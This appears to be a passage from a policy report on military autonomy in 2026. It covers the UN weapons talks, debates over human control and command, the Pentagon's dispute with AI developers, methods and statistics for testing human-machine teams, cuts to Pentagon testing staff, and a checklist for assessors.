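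### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

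*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 member states must agree, so any one can block a text. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to A News. This wide support for a treaty is of limited use without the countries that build many of the weapons.

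The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, so the new mandate has a starting point (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch saw it as further delay. Both views are reasonable, because the states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument but have not decided whether it will be binding.

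### Approval, command and speed

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the usual definition of these weapons, a ban would require a person to approve each target. Supporters point out that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh expected harm against military advantage, and supporters argue that nobody can do this properly without knowing the target and its surroundings.

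Some critics of these weapons want narrower rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. Under either proposal, a ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles. The UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals could eventually obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

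These proposals try to protect what is commonly called "meaningful human control", but states never agreed on what that requires. As Hepworth and colleagues note, the UN experts now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Governments can accept the newer phrase more easily, partly because it lets each of them decide what is appropriate.

Others would exercise human control mainly through the weapon's design and the orders given before a mission. American and British policies are based on this position, and Hepworth and colleagues develop it furthest in their 2026 proposal for "meaningful human command". They object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages them in detail. Their alternative draws on Australian doctrine, in which control concerns how subordinates carry out an order, while command also includes responsibility,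 authority and accountability for the whole operation.

Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet several principles of this style of command, depending on the machine's role. A lieutenant who goes beyond the commander's intent can explain why and face a court martial, but a machine cannot. The commander would therefore have to answer for more of a machine's actions than a lieutenant's, even though the lieutenant's behaviour is easier to predict. Unless commanders can refuse to use a machine they lack confidence in, the proposal could make them responsible for actions they have little influence over.

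A third group argues that waiting for approval can lose a battle. The case is strongest in missile defence. A missile flying low over the sea at about three times the speed of sound covers roughly one kilometre a second. If a ship's radar first detects it at 30 kilometres, the crew has half a minute to respond. If five missiles arrive at once, the crew has six seconds for each. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine applies similar reasoning to war in general. NDTV reports that the doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

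Speed is a weaker argument when the attacker chooses the timing. Nothing about the school at Minab or the buildings around it required a decision within seconds, and American staff could have spent weeks before the war checking the target. A force may need automatic fire against incoming missiles without needing it, or very quick approval, for planned strikes. The Congressional Research Service also cites an official American argument from 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and so spare civilians. That may be true of some weapons, but a force would have to measure their accuracy in each case.

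At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses questioned whether human approval was enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could always recognise a bad recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking whether the software relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators could reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Those questions would have helped anyone examining the Patriot in 2002 more than a general debate about autonomy.

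### The Pentagon and AI developers

Software developers have also tried to set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, blacklisted the company, and a US appeals court has since upheld that decision, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

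Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators asked inspectors general to investigate two reported failures. One was the strike at Minab. The other was a military interdiction that US forces reportedly called off after intelligence sent out by Special Operations Command Pacific turned out to contain false information from an AI. The senators did not provide evidence that established either failure. As background to the failures, they cited the Pentagon's treatment of an AI vendor, which they did not name, and called it harassment.

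The administration's main concern is dependence on a supplier. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement is sensible for a weapon already in combat, since a company should not be able to switch it off during a battle. It does not settle whether a company may refuse to sell its product for a particular use.

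Developers know things about their models that a buyer may not, including where the models are unreliable. But they are private companies with no democratic mandate to decide how an army fights. A contract could require the developer to disclose known weaknesses and test results while leaving decisions about use to the government. It would also have to settle the disputed definitions that Tan describes, since it may be unclear whether a ban on "fully autonomous" use covers weapons that an operator can override.

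### Applying the rules to the accidents

A rule that a person must approve each attack would probably have saved the F/A-18 if the software enforced it. It would not have saved the Tornado or the airliner, because people approved both shots. Such a rule can stop a machine from firing unexpectedly, but people may still approve an attack because they accept the machine's mistaken advice, as many participants did in the experiments on automation bias.

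| Rule or proposal | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | no, crew approved | probably | no, captain approved |
| Directive 3000.09 | perhaps, through tests and training | perhaps, through a clearer display | perhaps, through a clearer display |
| JSP 936 | no, American weapon | no, American weapon | no, American weapon |
| Ban on weapons that target people | no | no | no |
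| Meaningful human command | perhaps, with limits set for Iraq | perhaps, with automatic mode off | unlikely |

Directive 3000.09 would have exempted the Patriot from senior review, since the system was defending against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. Its general requirements are more relevant to the causes. It requires that operators can easily see "which actions the system will perform". The officer who ordered the launchers to ready evidently did not know this. It also requires that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, and a realistic test for Iraq would have included many friendly aircraft. Whether these rules would have changed anything depends on how strictly testers applied them. The Army knew from exercises that the transponder system performed badly, but went to war without fixing it.

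British rules could not have protected the British crew, because an American unit fired the missile. Allies that fly together in 2030 will have the same problem with each other's uncrewed aircraft. Before an operation, they would need to agree on how each force's machines identify friendly aircraft and who can switch those machines out of automatic mode.

None of these rules would clearly have prevented the Minab strike either. Maven is not a weapon under Directive 3000.09, so the directive's rules on displays and testing do not apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should regulate the whole software chain, from detection to attack, as a weapon system. This would close a gap, but it is hard to decide where the chain starts, since a mapping program or a database of buildings may matter as much as the software that recommends a strike.

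### Effects on schedules to 2030

Existing rules will probably delay few of the capabilities on the experts' list. Directive 3000.09 does not cover uncrewed supply vehicles, maintenance software, unarmed decoys, or planning and targeting tools. The Air Force's new uncrewed jets will probably not need the senior review as long as pilots select each target. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles could also allow the jets to defend themselves automatically against missiles.

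A later decision to let the jets choose their own targets would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one and require both senior approvals. Swarms of one-way attack drones would need those approvals sooner, because much of their value lies in finding targets after the radio link fails. The rapid acquisition route would not avoid the review, since the directive counts prototypes in operational use as fielded. The directive sets no deadline for the officials' decision, so any delay is hard to estimate, although a waiver could remove it.

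The Pentagon is already shortening other reviews. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations. Under the memo, a delivery is a success only if operators have the training and permission to use the system lawfully and safely, which is close to a strict definition of fielding.

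A UN treaty is very unlikely to affect what forces field by 2030. If the experts finish in late 2028 and states adopt a binding protocol at once, it would enter into force six months after 20 countries consented to it. The convention's protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took about three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a new protocol would take effect in the second half of 2031, and only for the countries that joined it.

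## How to test a human-machine team before fielding

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, but leaves testers to decide what that means for a particular human-machine team. An assessor could work in five steps: define the task and record how the force does it now, test the machine, test people using the machine, repeat both tests under jamming and deception, and retest after each software update.

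### Five steps

In the invented mission, a fighter pilot sends two uncrewed jets to search a valley for air-defence radars. The assessor first needs a task that the team can fail, such as finding at least four of five missile batteries within 30 minutes without losing the fighter. The assessor should then compare the team with whatever else the force could buy for the same money, perhaps a second crewed fighter and some decoys. Comparing it with a lone fighter would prove little, because adding two jets will nearly always help.

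The next step is to test the machine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "failure path testing", in which testers give the software invalid inputs, cut its network connection or restrict its memory, and check that it fails in a controlled way. It also describes a method in which experts map who can give which commands, then look for commands that would be dangerous if they were missing, wrong, late or held too long. One group applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the problems were in the handover between human and software, so testing the machine can also reveal faults in the human-machine team.

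In the third step, ordinary operators do the task with and without the machine. Half the crews should start with the machine and half without, so that gains from practice are not mistaken for a benefit of the software, as may have happened in the first DASH round. If the machine can do the task alone, testers should also score it alone. Under the guidebook, the test depends on how people control the machine. If a person must approve each action, testers concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision. If the person only supervises, they check whether the machine raises an alarm when something is wrong and whether the person responds effectively.

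The fourth step adds an opponent who chooses when to jam and where to put decoys. Testers should combine jamming with decoys, because jamming can cut the link a pilot would use to correct a jet that has mistaken a decoy for a target. The opposing team should also know how the software behaves as well as an enemy would after several months of fighting it.

After an update, testers can rerun a fixed set of scenarios automatically, but they need to bring the crews back if the update changes what operators see or what the machine does without operator approval. Even an improvement can cause trouble, because pilots who have learned to ignore an unreliable alarm may keep ignoring it after the software is fixed.

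### Human readiness levels

In 2021 the American National Standards Institute approved the human readiness levels as a standard (ANSI/HFES 400-2021). The table follows a summary by See (2020), a human factors engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who worked on the standard.

| Human readiness level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | identified the relevant human abilities, limits and risks |
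| 2 | defined how people will use the system, and the design principles |
| 3 | set requirements that support human performance |
| 4 | modelled the design and tested parts of the task |
| 5 | had users evaluate prototypes in relevant simulations |
| 6 | matured the design through high-fidelity simulation |
| 7 | tested the design with representative users in an operational environment |
| 8 | tested and approved the complete system, with its users, in mission operations |
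| 9 | seen successful use across the full range of conditions, with continued monitoring |

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the US Army first deployed in 1981, shows how far human readiness can lag behind technology readiness. See and Morris (2016), in *Incorporating Human Readiness Levels at Sandia National Laboratories*, put it at technology readiness level 9, the top of the scale. The Army had designed it for a 60% chance of destroying a low-flying aircraft, but soldiers achieved 30%. See, Morris and colleagues (2018), in a later paper with the same title, explain that firing it took 18 steps and that its designers had assumed soldiers would perform perfectly.

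Small errors add up over 18 steps. If a soldier gets each step right 96% of the time and any mistake spoils the shot, the chance of getting all 18 right is 0.96¹⁸, or about 48%. These errors alone would roughly halve the missile's success rate.

Sources disagree about when the Army found the problem. See and colleagues write that it emerged during fielding, while Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* (2022) reports that the missile would have achieved 30% if the Army had fielded the original design. Nobody rated the Stinger for human readiness at the time. But the Johns Hopkins account also mentions that the analysis of the soldier's task was incomplete and that the weapon was not required to be portable, so the Stinger arguably fell short of level 3.

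A high human readiness level does not prove that a team is worth having, because the scale does not compare the team with another way of doing the job. A rating also applies only to the arrangement the developers tested, so a level 8 rating for one pilot with two jets is weak evidence that the same pilot would be ready to work with four.

The Pentagon was at first reluctant to add another scale. By 2025 it was adopting the standard, according to Yalim and Handley (2025) in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*. For AI, they propose one technical condition and one user condition at every level. In their example, software that ranks maintenance jobs would have to meet its performance targets and present the ranking in a way that engineers and managers can use.

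### Six measures of a team

| Measure | What to record for the pilot and two jets |
|---|---|
| Mission result | batteries found and aircraft lost, compared with the alternative |
| Time | minutes from first detection to a correct decision, including checks |
| Error type | real batteries missed, and harmless objects labelled as batteries |
| Workload | the pilot's own rating, physiological signs, and other tasks neglected |
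| Calibrated trust | share of good advice accepted and share of bad advice rejected |
| Recovery | time to notice a fault, time to regain control, and the result afterwards |

The mission result should decide most cases, and the other five measures help explain it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. Averaging the two kinds of error, missed targets and false alarms, can also mislead. If the jets find nine of ten batteries but also label nine civilian radars as batteries, they miss only 10% of the real targets, but half of their reports are false.

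Calibrated trust takes the most care to measure because a team's overall accuracy can hide whether the team has it. Suppose two crews get the same yes-or-no advice from the same software on the same cases. One crew accepts all of it, and the other rejects equal numbers of good and bad recommendations. Both crews get the same number of answers right, because rejecting bad advice gives the right answer and rejecting good advice gives the wrong one.

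| Crew | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Team accuracy when 90% of advice is good | Team accuracy when 70% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| Selective | 90% | 20% | 89% | 87% |

In good conditions the crews look equally capable. When jamming or decoys lower the software's accuracy to 70%, the trusting crew makes 21.5 mistakes per 100 decisions and the selective crew makes 13. A test only in good conditions would miss this difference. Very reliable software gives too few bad recommendations for testers to measure it, so they have to plant some errors without telling the crews which recommendations are wrong.

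### Official test guidance

The main US rules for operational testing, the final stage, are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must hide some test data from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to it. The hidden data must include both unfamiliar examples and ones that resemble the training data. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attempts to poison its data and fool it with deceptive inputs.

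The manual's section on people covers most of the measures above. Testers evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual's list of measures defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a tester who followed it literally could overlook the strain on the operator. Elsewhere, though, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. It also requires each programme to set criteria for further tests after fielding.

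The manual does not apply to generative AI, including the language models that staffs use with Maven, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to add both once test methods mature. The 2025 guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, although a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers the earlier testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly. Neither guidebook is binding in the way the manual is. The Department of Defense also concedes that its measures of human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature.

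General test policy has weaknesses too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO found the Pentagon's policies did not fully match good commercial practice and made 13 recommendations. Good commercial practice is to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use detailed digital models of the product and keep collecting user feedback.

The closest NATO equivalent is the working group's definition of meaningful human control, which the National Academies summarise. It is a set of conditions rather than a test manual, but an assessor can turn each condition into a test:

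- Freedom of choice: do operators ever reject the machine's advice, and does anyone penalise them for it?
- Ability to affect the system: does the jet obey an order to break off?
- Time: how many seconds remain after the operator has understood the message?
- Understanding of the situation: if testers freeze the display, can the operator describe what is happening?
- Prediction: can the operator say what the machine will do next, and is the answer right?

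Britain's JSP 936 leaves each project team to set limits on decision time and on the number of machines per operator. The teams could base those limits on answers to questions like these.

### How many trials are enough

A few successful flights cannot show that a failure is rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

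(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing 1% of the time would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 5%, the same calculation gives 59. If the test plan allows one or two failures, it needs more trials.

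| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 5% | Trials to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The YFQ-42A made roughly 43 flights up to the April 2026 crash. Even if all of them had gone without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate per flight was probably below 7%.

A good system can also fail this test by bad luck. A system that fails once in 200 trials on average has half the failure rate that the 1% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure (0.995²⁹⁹). A force that wants to avoid rejecting good systems needs a longer test that allows some failures. It also has to set the length in advance, because testers who keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad systems.

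Showing that a new team beats the present method takes a different calculation. If the present method succeeds in 70% of missions and the new team in 80%, testers would need about 290 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the present method succeeded in only 50%, about 40 runs of each would be enough. Small trials can therefore detect large improvements, but they cannot show whether a costly new system is slightly better.

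All these numbers apply to one set of conditions and one version of the software. Testing with and without jamming, and with and without decoys, makes four combinations. Proving a failure rate below 1% in each would take 299 trials per combination, or 1,196 in total. At one sortie every working day, testing just one combination would take about 14 months, and the software would probably have changed several times by then.

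### What simulation can miss

Simulation is the only practical way to run that many trials. It also lets testers create conditions that are too rare or dangerous to fly, such as a missile attack on the jets while their link is failing. The Pentagon's manual calls for mixtures of real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. The guidebook describes software that searches a simulation for points where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. If the simulated jets suddenly became worse at recognising radars when a jammer came within 25 kilometres, testers could use their few real flights to test around that distance.

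Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure show that failures are rare in the simulator, but they don't show that failures are rare in the aircraft unless the simulator is accurate in every way that matters. A simulator that used the same wrong weight and balance data as the YFQ-42A's autopilot would probably have shown a normal take-off, however many times engineers ran it.

People also behave differently in a simulator, where nobody dies and the session ends at a known time. Testers can add noise, fatigue and time pressure, but not much fear. A simulated enemy uses only the tactics its developers programmed.

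A partial remedy is to use the simulator to predict the result of each real flight beforehand, including how long the pilot will take to respond. If the predictions match the results of 30 flights chosen for their difficulty, the assessor can reasonably give the simulated runs some weight. If the pilots take twice as long to respond as predicted, the simulated mission results are probably too optimistic.

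### US testing capacity since 2025

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 after a series of weapon failures, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The office then shrank quickly, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

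| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| All other posts | 41 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that nearly 100 civilian posts were cut, compared with 59 in GAO's table. Whichever figure is correct, the teams that cover aircraft and ground robots have recovered least.

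The office also oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. GAO attributes that reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

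New uncrewed systems may get even less scrutiny than these averages suggest. The rapid acquisition route, where 18 of 40 programmes started with immature technology, is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. Testing is still needed, as KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten AI projects in GAO's October survey had identified risks in operational use.

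The services' own testers are trying to start earlier. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center observed the July 2026 exercise with uncrewed jets at Creech Air Force Base. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that exercises run by units let his teams collect data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", MeriTalk reports. This makes sensible use of flights that would happen anyway, and testers can see how ordinary airmen handle the jets while there is still time to modify them.

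Observing an exercise provides weaker evidence than a test, though, because units plan exercises to learn and practise. They may avoid the conditions in which the jets are most likely to perform badly, and they will seldom repeat a mission without the jets for comparison. The Air Force could learn much more from these exercises if the test centre chose a few of the scenarios and decided beforehand what to measure.

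### Test risk and operational risk

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the uncrewed jet programme, thinks the April crash vindicated its approach. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he says the Air Force chose to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" so that it could field the jets sooner. Losing a prototype over the desert is better than discovering the fault in a squadron, and delay also carries risk, since crews without the jets must do dangerous work themselves. CNAS makes a related argument that test safety rules should recognise the lower risk to life when nobody is on board.

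The case against lengthy testing is strongest for software. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its organisations to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, and gave a new board the power to waive test requirements not set by law. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* accepts that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but argues that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relies on vendors' scores. Haste could slow adoption, because operators avoid tools they don't trust. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

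These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Helfrich defends taking risks during tests, while his critics object to skipping tests. A crash is useful only if someone records the cause and corrects it before units rely on the aircraft. His argument also works better for jets than for targeting software, because a crash is obvious, while a wrong entry in a target list may go unnoticed until after the strike.

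A force can probably test a planning tool in thirty days, but only if it has prepared. A computer could run thousands of test problems overnight, but testers would also need to run about ten trials a day with people to complete 299 in that time. A permanent group of trained crews with ready-made scenarios and hidden test data could do this, while an office that had to recruit crews and write scenarios for each new model could not. If a force can't test a system fully, it can still field it for the uses it has tested, for example by allowing uncrewed jets to scout but not to fire.

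### A checklist for assessors

Authority to use a system can change faster than the system itself. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policy to change more often. An assessor should therefore answer all five questions for the same date and software version. A clear "no" to the question about performance means the capability is not worth having yet. A "no" to any of the others means it is not ready for operations, even if the machines have been delivered.

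| Area | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Does an operational unit have the planned number of complete systems, including the software? | acceptance records, not orders or flight announcements |
| Performance | Does the team do the task better than the alternative at similar cost, including under jamming and deception? | results for both, with the number of trials and all failures |
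| People | Can ordinary operators use it, notice its mistakes and recover from them? | human readiness level 8, and rates of accepting good and bad advice |
| Supply | Can the unit repair the machines and replace losses at a wartime rate? | stocks of parts and batteries, support staff and monthly production |
| Authority to use | May this unit use this version for this task, and who answers for the decision? | legal and safety approvals, rules of engagement and a named commander |
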